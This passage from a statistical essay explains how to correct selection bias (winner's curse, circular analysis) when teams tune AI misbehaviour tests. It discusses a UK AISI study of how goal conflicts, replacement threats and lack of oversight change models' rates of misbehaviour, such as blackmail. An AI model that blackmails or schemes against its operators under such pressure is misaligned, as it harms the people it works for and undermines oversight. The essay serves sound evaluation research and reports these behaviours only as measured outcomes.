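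*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) describes a closely related test in simpler terms. At the 10% level, the winner's effect is significant only if its p-value is less than a tenth of the next smallest p-value. A winner with a p-value of 0.001 would not pass if another version had 0.002.

Andrews and colleagues also use real data to show how much conditioning widens the intervals. In 50 American commuting zones, they selected neighbourhoods where children from poor families seemed likely to earn the most as adults. Ordinary intervals for the expected gain in income rank were 1.13 percentile points wide on average, and conditional intervals were 21.46 points wide.

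Their *hybrid* intervals averaged 3.58 points. The method starts with simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough that they probably all contain their candidates' true values. It then conditions on which candidate won and on the winner's true value lying inside its simultaneous interval. The hybrid interval therefore can't extend beyond the simultaneous one, even when the top estimates are nearly tied. For twelve equally precise versions, a simple simultaneous interval (the Bonferroni correction) extends about 2.9 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96.

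The hybrid interval has a weaker guarantee. It contains the winner's true value in at least 95% of all searches, but not necessarily in 95% of the searches that end with a particular version. A simulation by Neufeld and colleagues shows why this can matter, although it used Bonferroni intervals instead of hybrid ones. One candidate's true value was four standard errors better than the rest. The nominal 90% intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when a worse candidate had won. In those cases, an evaluator is wrong about which version fails most and too confident about how often the chosen version fails.

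*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers another method with an unconditional guarantee, the *zoom correction*, which corrects mainly for the candidates that had a realistic chance of winning. As the winner's lead grows, the zoom interval approaches the ordinary one. The hybrid interval never quite does, because it reserves part of its permitted error for the simultaneous step. The zoom correction also works without normally distributed data, so it suits counts of failures in small batches. Conditional methods that rely on a normal approximation are riskier for such data. In simulations in *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022), they produced short intervals that contained the true value too rarely.

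None of these methods is best for every purpose. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) simulated experiments with several treatments and found that the hybrid intervals were stable but wider than necessary. In the same simulations, the uncorrected estimate worked best when the treatments differed greatly, and cross-fitting, a form of repeated sample splitting, worked best when they were similar.

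A team that has not yet chosen its version can avoid very wide conditional intervals by adding some randomness to the choice. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) select by lottery, giving each candidate a probability that rises exponentially with its score. The analyst knows these probabilities exactly, so the correction is easy to calculate. In their main comparison, the standard conditional intervals were about six times as wide as theirs, and the zoom intervals failed to give conditional coverage. The lottery sometimes picks a candidate with a slightly lower score, but an evaluator can easily accept that because an ablation doesn't need the version that fails most.

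### Human editors and logged searches

All these corrections require a rule for which results would have led the team to keep a version of the environment, and human editors rarely have one. In the blackmail scenario, for instance, the team edited in response to the model's plans rather than a fixed number of failures.

Guessing the stopping rule afterwards is unsafe because the conditional estimate depends on it. Suppose a version failed in 3 of 20 runs. The estimate is 14.3% if the team would have stopped at one failure, 11.4% if it would have required two, and zero if it would have required three. Team members may disagree in good faith about which rule they would have followed.

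Editors respond to more than the number of failures. They may keep a version with one failure because the model's reasoning was unusually explicit, or drop a version with four because the model seemed confused. Nobody can calculate the probability of such decisions. *Inferactive data analysis* (2017) extends conditional inference to analysts who explore their data interactively, but says the method doesn't cover every scenario. Neufeld and colleagues say the full conditional method is unlikely to suit choices made through ad hoc, unrecorded exploration. The safe course for a human editor is to condition on every transcript that anyone read, which leaves only fresh runs for the estimate and so amounts to sample splitting.

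An automated search can do better if it logs its rule. The log should contain every version and its results, the scoring instructions, the stopping rule, and the settings and random seeds of the model that writes the edits. An evaluator can then correct the estimate by replaying the last decision:

1. Assume a true failure rate for the final version.
2. Simulate many batches of runs at that rate and apply the logged rule to each.
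3. Discard the batches that the rule would have rejected.
4. Check whether the observed number of failures would be unusual among the remaining batches.

Repeating this for a range of failure rates gives a confidence interval, made up of the rates at which the observed count would not be unusual. Fithian and colleagues recommend such simulation when no formula is available. It can handle rules that are too complicated to work out algebraically, such as "stop at two failures, or at one if the previous version had none".

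Replay takes little compute only if the rule depends on scores. At a true rate of 2%, about one 20-run batch in 17 has two or more failures, so collecting 1,000 passing batches takes about 17,000 simulated batches, which a computer can generate in moments. If the rule depends on a language model's reading of the transcripts, each batch needs 20 realistic transcripts. Producing them with the model under test would take about 334,000 runs, and a few thousand fresh runs of the final version of the environment would give a better estimate.

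### What remains after a perfect correction

Conditional inference corrects for luck in the discovery batch, but it still estimates the failure rate, or the threat's effect, in the version the team chose. In the earlier illustration, where wording alone gave a threat an odds ratio of 2.3, a conditional analysis with enough runs would also arrive at 2.3. Removing the inflation that comes from the choice of version requires an assumption about how much true effects vary between versions, and Bayesian methods start from such an assumption.

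A job-training programme shows how large the remaining gap can be. Andrews and colleagues reanalysed JOBSTART, a randomised trial that offered training to American high-school dropouts at 13 sites in the 1980s. The effects on earnings were small and statistically insignificant at 12 of the sites, but at the other, a centre in San Jose, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. The US Department of Labor then tested the San Jose model at 12 new sites, where participants earned $1,135 less than the control group over the same period, with a standard error of about $1,315.

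Andrews and colleagues conclude that luck alone can't explain why the San Jose result failed to replicate. They had good reason to suspect the winner's curse, because in simulations based on the trial, the ordinary estimate for the best site was too high about 85% of the time. But when they applied the conditional and hybrid corrections to the real data, the results for San Jose stayed close to the uncorrected ones. The San Jose centre had also produced large gains in a separate randomised trial. They suggest that its programme may have depended on something the new sites lacked, such as its connections with local employers.

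## When does shrinking the estimate give a better answer?

Conditional methods correct a version's failure rate using only that version's runs and the rule that selected it. The genetics paper *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* points out that such a correction ignores every other genetic variant in the study. *Shrinkage* uses the other results too and pulls an extreme estimate towards their average. If most versions of an environment fail in about 2% of runs, a version that fails in 3 of its first 20 runs (15%) probably has a true rate between 2% and 15%.

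### The normal model

Let y be a version's observed log-odds of failure and s its standard error. Suppose the true log-odds of all versions follow a normal distribution with centre m and standard deviation τ. This distribution is the *prior*, because it describes what to expect of a version before anyone runs it. The best estimate of the version's true log-odds is then

shrunken estimate = m + w(y − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

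The weight w is the share of the variation between observed results that comes from true differences. The estimate barely moves when there are many runs, because s is small, but it moves most of the way to the centre when there are few.

A version that fails in 3 of 20 runs has observed log-odds of ln(3/17) = −1.73, with a standard error of √(1/3 + 1/17) = 0.63. If the log-odds across versions have a mean of −4, a failure rate of about 1.8%, and a standard deviation of 1, the weight on the observed value is 1/(1 + 0.39) = 0.72. The shrunken log-odds are then −4 + 0.72 × 2.27 ≈ −2.37, or a failure rate of about 8.5%, compared with 15% observed and 11.4% from the conditional estimate for a team that required two failures. With 30 failures in 200 runs, the same observed rate, the shrunken estimate would be 13.9%.

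The normal approximation is rough for so few failures, and it can't be used when there are none, because the observed log-odds are then minus infinity. Exact binomial probabilities avoid both problems. For a version with 3 failures in 20, they give an average failure rate of 8.0% with the same prior, and a 95% interval from 1.8% to 19%.

The answer depends heavily on τ:

| Standard deviation of versions (τ) | Range that holds 95% of true failure rates | Shrunken estimate for 3 failures in 20 |
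|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% to 4.7% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 0.3% to 11.5% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 0.04% to 48% | 12.6% |

### Tweedie's formula

*Empirical Bayes* methods estimate the prior from the data. The statistician Bradley Efron studied a particularly simple one in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). Tweedie's formula, which Herbert Robbins first reported in 1956, needs only the distribution of the observed estimates. If f(y) is their density and all have standard error s, then

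average true value, given y = y + s² × (slope of ln f at y)

The formula follows from writing f(y) as the average of the normal density φ((y − μ)/s)/s over all true values μ. Differentiating with respect to y multiplies each term by −(y − μ)/s². The slope of ln f is therefore −(y − average μ given y)/s², and rearranging gives the formula. Above the peak of the distribution, the density falls as y rises, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the estimate. If f is normal, the formula reduces to the one in the previous section.

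The correction depends on the shape of the prior. García Rasines's lecture notes, *Selective Inference*, use Efron's example of 5,000 estimates with a standard error of 1, whose true values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The goal is to estimate the true values behind the 100 largest estimates. In that region ln f has a slope of almost exactly −1, so the formula subtracts about 1 from each estimate, however large it is. With a normal prior, it would subtract more from the larger ones.

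Efron estimated the slope by sorting the results into bins and fitting a smooth curve to the logarithm of the counts. This works well in genetics, where a study has hundreds of thousands of variants. A team with a dozen versions has only one or two points near the top, which is too few to fit a reliable curve there.

Failure counts have their own exact formula, which needs no normal approximation. Among versions with x failures in n runs,

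average odds of failure = (x + 1)/(n − x) × (share of versions with x + 1 failures)/(share with x failures)

If true log-odds follow the prior in the worked example, 2,000 versions with 20 runs each would include about 55 with three failures and 21 with four. The versions with three failures then have average odds of 4/17 × 21/55 = 0.090, a rate of about 8.2%. The formula also works for versions that never failed. About 1,280 versions would have no failures and 471 would have one, so those with none have average odds of 1/20 × 471/1,280 = 0.018, a rate of about 1.8%. But among twelve versions, the expected number with exactly four failures is only 0.13, so a team with that few has to assume a shape for the prior.

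### Shrinking a significant ablation

Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, argue for shrinking estimates when researchers focus on significant results. They plotted more than a million test statistics from medical papers published between 1976 and 2019 and found strikingly few between −2 and 2, the range of non-significant results. They proved that significant estimates exaggerate the effect more as power falls, which earlier work had shown by simulation. They also proved that when power is below 50%, the ordinary confidence interval around a significant estimate contains the true effect less often than it should.

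Their remedy is the normal model centred at zero. For a fixed true effect, shrinkage reduces noise but pulls the average estimate towards zero. But researchers who pick out large estimates want to know how large the true effects behind them are, and if the prior is right, the shrunken estimates are correct on average for those effects. As the cutoff for picking out estimates rises, the average exaggeration of the raw estimates grows, while the average error in the size of the shrunken ones approaches zero.

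Suppose an ablation gives an odds ratio of 4, which is 1.39 on the log scale, with a standard error of 0.63. If true log odds ratios have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.63, the shrinkage weight is one half and the shrunken odds ratio is 2, compared with 1.5 from conditioning on significance. If the standard error is 0.35 instead, shrinkage gives 2.9 and conditioning gives 3.9. Conditioning makes almost no correction for selection when a result is far beyond the significance cutoff. Shrinkage still lowers the estimate, because effects that large are rare under this prior.

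To learn how large effects usually are, van Zwet and Cator needed unfiltered results. They collected 732 test statistics from 51 articles in which researchers had screened many predictors one at a time before building a larger model. The researchers reported these preliminary results before choosing among them, so small effects were still included. No comparable collection exists for ablations of AI evaluations.

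### Why a Bayesian posterior can ignore the search

A *posterior* is the probability distribution for a true value once the prior and the data are combined. The statistician Philip Dawid argued in *Selection paradoxes of Bayesian inference* (1994) that selection doesn't change the posterior. García Rasines quotes him as writing that it makes no difference whether someone picked the quantity before or after seeing the results.

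In a simulation in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's* (Senn, 2008), picking the drug with the highest result made almost no difference to the average true effect for a given observed result. Senn drew the true effects of ten drugs from a known normal distribution, added noise with four times the variance of those effects, and repeated this 1,000 times. In half of the repeats he picked a drug at random, and in the other half he picked the one with the highest result. The winners had higher observed results, but the slope of true effects against observed ones was 0.19 for random drugs and 0.20 for winners, both close to the theoretical value of 0.2.

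If the versions' true failure rates follow the prior in the worked example, those with 3 failures in 20 have an average failure rate of 8.0%. This average is the same whether a version was the only one the team tried or the one with the most failures out of twelve, because the prior already accounts for the many versions that fail less often.

The argument depends entirely on the prior being right. A very wide prior, which people often choose to avoid influencing the result, gives almost exactly the uncorrected 15%. García Rasines explains that such a prior is far from neutral after selection, because it implies that the true value is probably so large that luck played little part in the choice.

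The prior also has to describe how versions resemble each other. Senn gives an example in which the best drug has an observed effect of 3, the other drugs average 1, and the variance of the noise is half that of the true effects. If the drugs are independent, the best drug's estimate is 2, however many others were tested. If they instead belong to one chemical class and share part of their effect, the estimate depends on how much of the variation in true effects is between classes. With 100 drugs, it is about 1.0 if all of the variation is between classes, and about 2.2 if only a quarter is. The best drug's data alone are not enough to choose between these priors.

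Versions of one story tend to have similar failure rates, just as drugs in one class tend to have similar effects. In the search described earlier, every version had a true failure rate of 2%. An evaluator who took the prior from other environments and treated versions as independent would still estimate a rate of about 8.5% for a version with 3 failures. A model that gives each story its own average would come much closer to 2%, because the other versions of that story rarely failed.

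A correct prior isn't enough for some kinds of search. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) consider a company that runs online experiments. A correct prior is enough if the company tests many different product changes and estimates the effects of those that pass. But if it tests one change repeatedly and uses only the tests that passed, it must also correct for selection.

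The second situation arises in misbehaviour tests when a team reruns the same version until a batch contains enough failures, then analyses only that batch. The team can correct for this by including all the batches or using a truncated likelihood. Edits that leave the true failure rate unchanged create the same problem, because each new batch still samples the same rate.

### The versions that nobody reports

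A team has to learn the prior from every version it tried, including those that never failed. Under the prior in the worked example, 64% of versions produce no failure in 20 runs. The average failure rate across all versions is 2.8%, which is above the prior's centre of 1.8% because a few versions fail often. Versions with at least one failure have an observed failure rate averaging 7.8%. A team that saw only these versions and centred the prior on 7.8% would shrink the 15% result to 12.5% instead of 8.5%.

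Published evaluations seldom include the failed drafts. Järviniemi and colleagues published unusually complete data, with counts for every combination of model and finished environment. Some of the eleven environments required a dozen or so modifications, but the counts don't include the earlier versions. A reader can therefore shrink the estimate for one finished environment towards the estimates for the others, but not towards the results from the drafts it replaced.

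A complete record would also help with selection on versions, which fresh runs can't remove. In the earlier example, a threat with no general effect showed an odds ratio of 2.3 because the team had kept the best of twelve versions. That version failed in 8.5% of runs with the threat, and the average version in 1.8%, a difference of 1.63 on the log-odds scale. If the correlation ρ between a version's wording effects with and without the threat is 0.5, half of that difference, 0.81, should disappear when the threat is ablated, even if threats have no effect. Subtracting 0.81 from the logarithm of 2.3 leaves approximately 0, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.

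A team can make this correction only if it has recorded the failure rates of the discarded versions, with enough runs to estimate their average, and has a value for ρ, which placebo ablations could supply. Estimating the average and ρ takes many runs when the average version fails less than 2% of the time.

### Effects that differ between environments

Shrinkage can also apply directly to the effect of a factor. A *hierarchical model* gives each environment its own effect and treats these effects as draws from a common distribution. Let c be the average log odds ratio across environments and ω the standard deviation of the true effects around it. If an environment's measured effect has standard error s, its shrunken effect is

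c + ω²/(ω² + s²) × (measured effect − c)

Suppose threats have an average odds ratio of 1.5 and ω is 0.5. One environment shows an odds ratio of 6, with a standard error of 0.5 on the log scale. The weight is one half, so the shrunken odds ratio is 3.

Järviniemi and colleagues considered a model of this kind but didn't use it. In such a model, environments where a factor's effect can't be measured accurately would hardly change the estimate of its general effect. They instead used a regression in which a factor has the same effect in every environment.

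A rough calculation shows why eleven environments are too few for the hierarchical model. If the effects in eleven environments have a standard deviation of 1, and each is measured almost perfectly, the 95% interval for ω still runs from 0.7 to 1.75. With four environments, a realistic number for some models, it runs from 0.6 to 3.7. For example, OpenAI's o3 produced no failure in seven of the eleven environments, so only the other four provide evidence about which factors change its odds of failure.

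More environments wouldn't help if they all came from the same kind of search. Suppose a team builds eleven environments and, for each, keeps whichever of twelve versions produces the most failures with the threat switched on. With the earlier values of τ and ρ, a threat with no general effect would still appear to have an average odds ratio of about 2.3, with a typical 95% interval from 1.2 to 4.1. The hierarchical model would pull each environment's estimate towards this inflated average. To find the right average, the team would have to ablate some versions it had not selected, but failures are so rare in those versions that their odds ratios are very hard to measure.

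### A test on self-improving language models

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested shrinkage on a search that resembles tuning. Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions to get better at classifying questions, sorting messages from bank customers or solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the model saw four of its mistakes and wrote four new instructions. Under the simplest rule, the best-scoring new instruction replaced the current one if it scored higher on a small selection set. Hu and Tang used the same set for all 20 rounds and measured true accuracy on 600 other questions.

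In the preregistered runs with this rule, the final score on a selection set of 16 questions was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than true accuracy, depending on the model and task. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In a later experiment, a newer model started from an instruction that was already good. With 16 questions, the reported gains on two tasks averaged 12.5 and 14.1 points, while true accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

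Hu and Tang then compared ways to report the total gain. For the shrunken estimate, they measured how much the four candidates' scores differed in each round and subtracted the part that noise would explain. This gave the share of a winner's lead that was probably real, and they reduced each accepted lead accordingly. For the audit, they scored only the first and latest instructions on 64 questions not used in the selection. The table gives the average error in percentage points, then the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical error in a single run.

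| Reported gain | 16 questions | 64 questions | 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the selection set | +10.8 / 15.5 | +6.1 / 9.0 | +1.8 / 4.7 |
| Shrunken | +0.7 / 10.7 | −0.7 / 7.6 | −1.4 / 5.3 |
| Audit on 64 new questions | 0.0 / 5.7 | −0.1 / 6.3 | 0.0 / 6.7 |

Shrinkage removed most of the average error with small selection sets, but it left large errors in single runs. With 16 questions, even the average error for particular combinations of model and task ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Shrinkage removed too much on question classification, where the first rewrites brought large real gains, and too little on the other two tasks. All four candidates in a round were compared with the same current instruction on the same questions, so luck in that comparison moved their scores together, and this shared error can't be detected from the differences between candidates.

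Misbehaviour tests have shared errors too. If the model that scores the transcripts wrongly flags harmless behaviour, it raises the measured failure rate of every version, and therefore the average towards which the estimates shrink.

The audit needed 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the search used with 16 questions. It would be less informative for rare failures, since 64 fresh runs of a version with a 2% failure rate would produce 1.3 failures on average. Hu and Tang did not test agents, but they expect the winner's curse to be larger for agents if results also vary randomly from run to run.

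Their work also suggests that one prior may not fit a whole search. In a pilot study of the smallest model on question classification, the average effect was +5.6 points for a first rewrite and −9.4 points for later ones. Early and late edits to a misbehaviour test may differ as much, so the record of versions should keep them in order.

### Correcting by resampling

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, correct the top scores on public leaderboards of language models without using a prior. Their example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks on which they compared 173 systems:

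1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the systems on the drawn tasks.
2. Record how far the winner's score on these tasks exceeds its score on all 500.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the excess.
4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), because a full set of tasks is less noisy, and subtract the result from the leader's published score.

This bootstrap draws fewer tasks than the benchmark contains so that the added noise outweighs the small score gaps between nearly tied systems. An ordinary bootstrap would treat those gaps as real.

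The correction lowered the top score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the method, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues ranked systems on half of the tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error for the top system from 2.38 points to 0.73.

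The method assumes a fixed set of versions and independent tasks. Tuning breaks the first assumption, because a team writes each version after seeing how the last one did. Rare failures cause a more basic problem. If twelve versions all have a true failure rate of 2%, about eight of them will show no failures in 20 runs. Resampling those runs always gives zero failures, so the calculation treats these versions as if they could never have had the highest failure rate by luck. For the correction to work, each version would need enough runs to produce several failures.

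### Keeping the large effects

A normal prior can shrink an unusually strong effect too much. Mudd and colleagues at Meta developed *hybrid shrinkage* to prevent this. They estimate a general prior variance g from past experiments, then give each experiment its own prior variance, which is (estimate² + g)/4 with their default settings. Estimates near zero get a narrow prior and shrink strongly, while very large ones barely change.

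For an ablation with a standard error of 0.63 and a general prior standard deviation of 0.63, the two methods compare as follows:

| Measured odds ratio | Ordinary shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 13 |

Mudd and colleagues tested this on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Compared with the uncorrected estimates, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average distance from the repeat result by 12% and hybrid shrinkage by 21%. They also simulated choices that depended on a second measure left out of the analysis, much as an evaluator may keep a version partly because of the model's reasoning. When the two measures were strongly correlated, ordinary shrinkage overcorrected. Hybrid shrinkage had less bias, but its mean squared error was still higher.

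An evaluator would need to estimate g from a collection of past ablations that were not selected for the size of their effects. Hybrid shrinkage also shrinks large estimates very little, which is risky when failures are rare, because moving from 1 failure in 20 to 6 in 20 already gives an odds ratio above 8. An ablation with no failures in one condition has no finite odds ratio to shrink.

### When a correction changes a decision

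A better estimate doesn't always lead to a different choice. Berman and colleagues distinguish the error in the winner's estimate from *regret*, the loss from failing to pick the truly best option. Suppose two versions have true failure rates of 30% and 25%, and the second wins with an observed rate of 40%. That estimate is 15 points above the winner's true rate and 10 points above the best true rate, so the regret is the difference, 5 points.

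Regret depends only on which option is chosen. In the simulations of Berman and colleagues, the uncorrected estimates were the best guide to that choice whenever the options differed. Shrinking the estimates towards a common centre leaves their order unchanged if every version has had the same number of runs, but the order can change if the numbers differ. With the prior from the worked example, the estimate for a version with 3 failures in 20 runs falls from 15% to 8.5%, which puts it below a version with 24 failures in 200, whose estimate falls only from 12% to 11.1%.

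Corrections matter more when a decision depends on the size of the estimate. A company that withholds a tool from a model if the failure rate exceeds 10% would withhold it at the observed 15% but allow it at the shrunken 8.5%. With a limit of 1%, it would withhold the tool at either estimate. The interval from 1.8% to 19% includes the 10% limit, which suggests that a company using that limit should collect more runs before deciding.

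Berman and colleagues also warn that removing bias usually makes an estimate noisier, so a company that compares a new treatment with a well-tested default may be unable to tell whether switching is worthwhile. Similarly, an evaluator could correct the estimated effect of an ablation and get an interval that includes zero, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the threat can be ignored.

Hu and Tang tried using a prior to decide which new instructions to accept. Their rule accepted an instruction only if both its measured gain and its shrunken gain were positive. With 16 questions, final accuracy was on average 2.1 points lower than with simply keeping whatever scored higher (95% interval for the difference −4.3 to 0.1). The rule did worst on the mathematics problems, where it lost 5.7 points and the prior came from a single pilot run.

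## Can the editing be done so that later ablations stay fair?

Fresh data, conditional inference and shrinkage all deal with a search that has already favoured one setting of a factor. An evaluator can also run the search so that it favours neither setting. If half of the tuning runs contain a threat and half don't, wording that produces failures only with the threat has no advantage over wording that produces them only without it.

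Järviniemi and colleagues partly followed this approach in their study for the UK AI Security Institute. They judged their edits on runs with randomly chosen models and factor settings, and looked for changes that raised the average failure rate across the mixture.

### Twelve factors at once

The study had six *strategic* factors, which change what a model with its own goals could gain or lose by misbehaving, and six *non-strategic* ones. The researchers sampled some settings more often than others.

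| Factor | Group | Settings and their shares of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Strategic | Model has a stated goal 89%, no goal 11% |
| Goal conflict | Strategic | Conflict with the company 75%, none 25% |
| Threat | Strategic | Replacement 50%, another threat 25%, none 25% |
| Action oversight | Strategic | No review 75%, human review 25% |
| Action efficacy | Strategic | Misbehaviour would work 85%, would not work 15% |
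| Reasoning privacy | Strategic | Eight settings, 5% to 25% each |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | Non-strategic | Neutral 45%, encourages creativity 40%, three warnings 5% each |
| Independence instruction | Non-strategic | Five settings, 5% to 40% each |
| Reasoning instruction | Non-strategic | Six settings, 5% to 30% each |
| Unrelated content | Non-strategic | Full 80%, minimal 20% |
| Date | Non-strategic | Eight dates, equal shares |
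| Reasoning tag | Non-strategic | Eight names, equal shares |

This is a *factorial design*, in which several factors vary independently in the same runs. On average, runs with and without a threat have the same mixture of dates, instructions and other settings, so each run provides evidence about all twelve factors. An evaluator who ablated one factor at a time would need separate runs for each.

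The settings in the table allow about 7.4 million configurations per environment. The study's 628,653 runs could cover only a small part of them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore used the additive regression introduced earlier, in which a baseline b and twelve factor contributions c sum to the log-odds of failure. When they analysed several models together, they used the same c for all of them. The analysis was Bayesian, with independent normal priors:

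b ~ Normal(−3, 3)

c ~ Normal(0, 1) for each setting of each factor

The first number is the mean and the second is the standard deviation. A baseline of −3 means a failure rate of about 5%, but the prior for b covers rates from about 0.01% to 95%. The priors give a 95% probability that the odds ratio between two settings of a factor is between 1/16 and 16. Priors this wide have little effect on the results when there are many failures. Six models had so little data that their results mostly reflected the priors, and the researchers left these models out of one of the main comparisons.

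The researchers collected between 122 and 9,844 runs for each pair of model and environment, with more runs where extra data would reduce uncertainty most. They then reweighted the data so that every model counted equally. The eleven environments came from six basic scenarios, so three variations of one scenario together counted as √3, or about 1.7, environments. Some factors didn't apply in every environment. The email spam filter, for instance, had no goal conflict or threat, so the researchers set those effects to zero there.

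### How mixed configurations reduce the bias

In the earlier model of wording effects, u₁ and u₀ are the effects of a version's wording with and without a factor. They have standard deviation τ and correlation ρ. Suppose the factor is present in a share w of the tuning runs. On the log-odds scale, the team then judges each version by

score = wu₁ + (1 − w)u₀

The best of K versions beats the average score by e_K standard deviations. The ablation is biased by u₁ − u₀, whose covariance with the score is τ²(1 − ρ)(2w − 1). Dividing this by the score's standard deviation and multiplying by e_K gives

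average inflation = e_K τ(1 − ρ)(2w − 1) / √(w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)ρ)

At w = 1 the bias equals the earlier result, (1 − ρ)τe_K. At w = 0.5 the numerator is zero, so there is no bias. The table uses the same illustrative values as before (K = 12, τ = 1, ρ = 0.5).

| Share of tuning runs with the setting | Apparent odds ratio if the factor has no general effect | Settings with this share in the Institute's study |
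|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.3 | None |
| 89% | 1.95 | Goal instruction |
| 85% | 1.8 | Misbehaviour would work |
| 80% | 1.7 | Full unrelated content |
| 75% | 1.6 | Goal conflict, no human review |
| 50% | 1.0 | None with only two settings |

Moving from 100% to 75% removes less than half of the inflation on the log-odds scale, so a mixture has to be close to 50/50 to remove most of it.

For a factor with more than two settings, the bias in comparing two of them depends on the difference between their shares of runs. Replacement threats appeared in 50% of runs and no threat in 25%. With the same illustrative values, a replacement threat with no general effect would appear to have an odds ratio of about 1.3. Each warning against misalignment appeared in 5% of runs, compared with 45% for the neutral instruction, so a useless warning would seem to cut the odds of failure by about a third.

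Järviniemi and colleagues gave extra weight to goal conflicts and similar settings because they expected more failures there, and they acknowledge that this increases the risk of circular analysis. But an even mixture would have needed only moderately more runs. If a version fails in 4% of runs with a goal conflict and 2% without one, the average failure rate is 3.5% when 75% of runs include the conflict and 3% when half do. The even split therefore needs about 17% more runs to produce the same number of failures. Even if the version failed only with the conflict present, the even split would need 50% more runs.

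Choosing models at random protects comparisons between models in the same way. In the earlier example, tuning against one model made it look worse than another by an odds ratio of 2.3, though both were equally prone to fail in general. If the team judges every version on 23 models, weighted equally, the tuning does not bias comparisons among those models. A new model whose wording effects have a correlation of 0.5 with those of each tuned model would look better than them by an odds ratio of only about 1.05.

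It helps to test every version on the same models and configurations. Otherwise a version may look better only because its batch happened to include more models that fail easily.

### Equal shares are sometimes not enough

Tuning on equal numbers of runs with and without a factor removes the bias only if the factor has no general effect. If a threat makes failures more common, most of the failures the team counts will come from runs with the threat, so the team will tend to favour wording that produces failures when the threat is present.

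Suppose the average version fails in 20% of runs with the threat and 5% without it, an odds ratio of 4.75. If the team splits its runs equally between the two conditions and picks the version with the most total failures out of twelve, the odds ratio in the chosen version will typically be about 7. The team can reduce this bias by estimating the log-odds of failure separately for each condition and choosing the version with the highest average of the two. This requires enough runs to see failures in both conditions.

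Unequal shares also make it harder to deal with luck in the tuning runs. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned that choosing data for a high combined response to conditions A and B can bias the comparison between them if one condition has fewer measurements. The average for that condition is noisier, so its lucky results influence the choice more.

In *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020) found that when researchers use the data to choose where to compare two conditions, whether the comparison stays fair depends on how they combine the conditions. They simulated recordings of brain activity with no true difference between two conditions, divided 100 trials between them in ratios from 10:90 to 50:50, and compared the conditions at the point where the combined signal peaked. Averaging all the trials together produced no bias at any ratio, but averaging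 each condition first and then taking the mean of the two averages made the condition with fewer trials look stronger at every ratio except 50:50.

For wording effects, weighting the conditions equally is better than pooling the runs. Suppose 89 tuning runs have a goal instruction and 11 don't. Pooling all 100 prevents luck from biasing the comparison, but it favours wording that works with the goal instruction. Equal weighting removes that advantage, but one chance failure among the 11 runs then counts as much as eight among the 89. Using the same number of runs for each condition avoids this conflict. If the numbers are unequal, the team can weight the conditions equally while tuning, then measure the effect only on fresh runs to remove the bias from luck.

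### What the Institute found

Järviniemi and colleagues asked how much of the variation in behaviour the strategic factors explain. They fitted their regression with the strategic factors alone, the non-strategic factors alone, all twelve factors, and no factors, and measured how well each version fitted the data. They averaged the improvement in fit from adding the strategic factors first and from adding them last, then divided that average by the improvement from adding all twelve.

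For example, suppose the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 units, the non-strategic ones alone by 50, and all twelve together by 100. The strategic factors add 60 if they are added first and 50 if they are added last. The average is 55, so their share is 55%. In the real data, their share was slightly over half on average, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models in the comparison.

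UK AISI acknowledges in its summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, that a different selection of factors might have produced a different split. Selection bias could also have exaggerated both sides of that split, because the researchers oversampled goal instructions and rarely sampled the warnings against misalignment.

The most influential strategic factors were goal instructions and goal conflicts. According to UK AISI, each changed the failure rate by a factor of roughly 1.5, depending on how capable the models were. This is no larger than the odds ratios of 1.95 and 1.6 that selection alone would produce for these two factors in the illustration. Choosing among three versions instead of twelve would lower those odds ratios to about 1.4 and 1.3. Some environments needed only a couple of modifications, so the smaller figures may be more realistic for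 them.

Järviniemi and colleagues think circular analysis "does not significantly undermine" their main findings, and that their conclusions about which factors matter most don't depend much on the details of the editing. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much bias remained. To do that, they would have needed data such as the failure rates of the discarded versions, or ablations in environments that nobody had tuned.

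The directions of the effects provide some evidence. When a goal instruction or goal conflict had a large effect on a model in one environment, it increased failures, as expected, in 92% of cases. The researchers take this as a sign of a general tendency in the models. But selection also pushes effects in the expected direction. In the illustration, a factor with no general effect still at least doubles or halves the odds of failure in some environments. It raises the odds in about 77% of those environments if it was present in 75% of tuning runs, and in about 87% if it was present in 89%. The observed 92% is higher, but many of these cases involve different models in the same few environments, so they are not independent.

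Action efficacy provides better evidence against a large bias. The setting in which misbehaviour would work appeared in 85% of runs, more often than goal conflict, but its effects were small and less consistent in direction. If unequal shares were the main cause of the results, efficacy should have shown a larger effect than goal conflict. However, this argument is weakened because the efficacy cues were often so short that selection would have inflated their effects less.

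### Are the tags and dates placebos?

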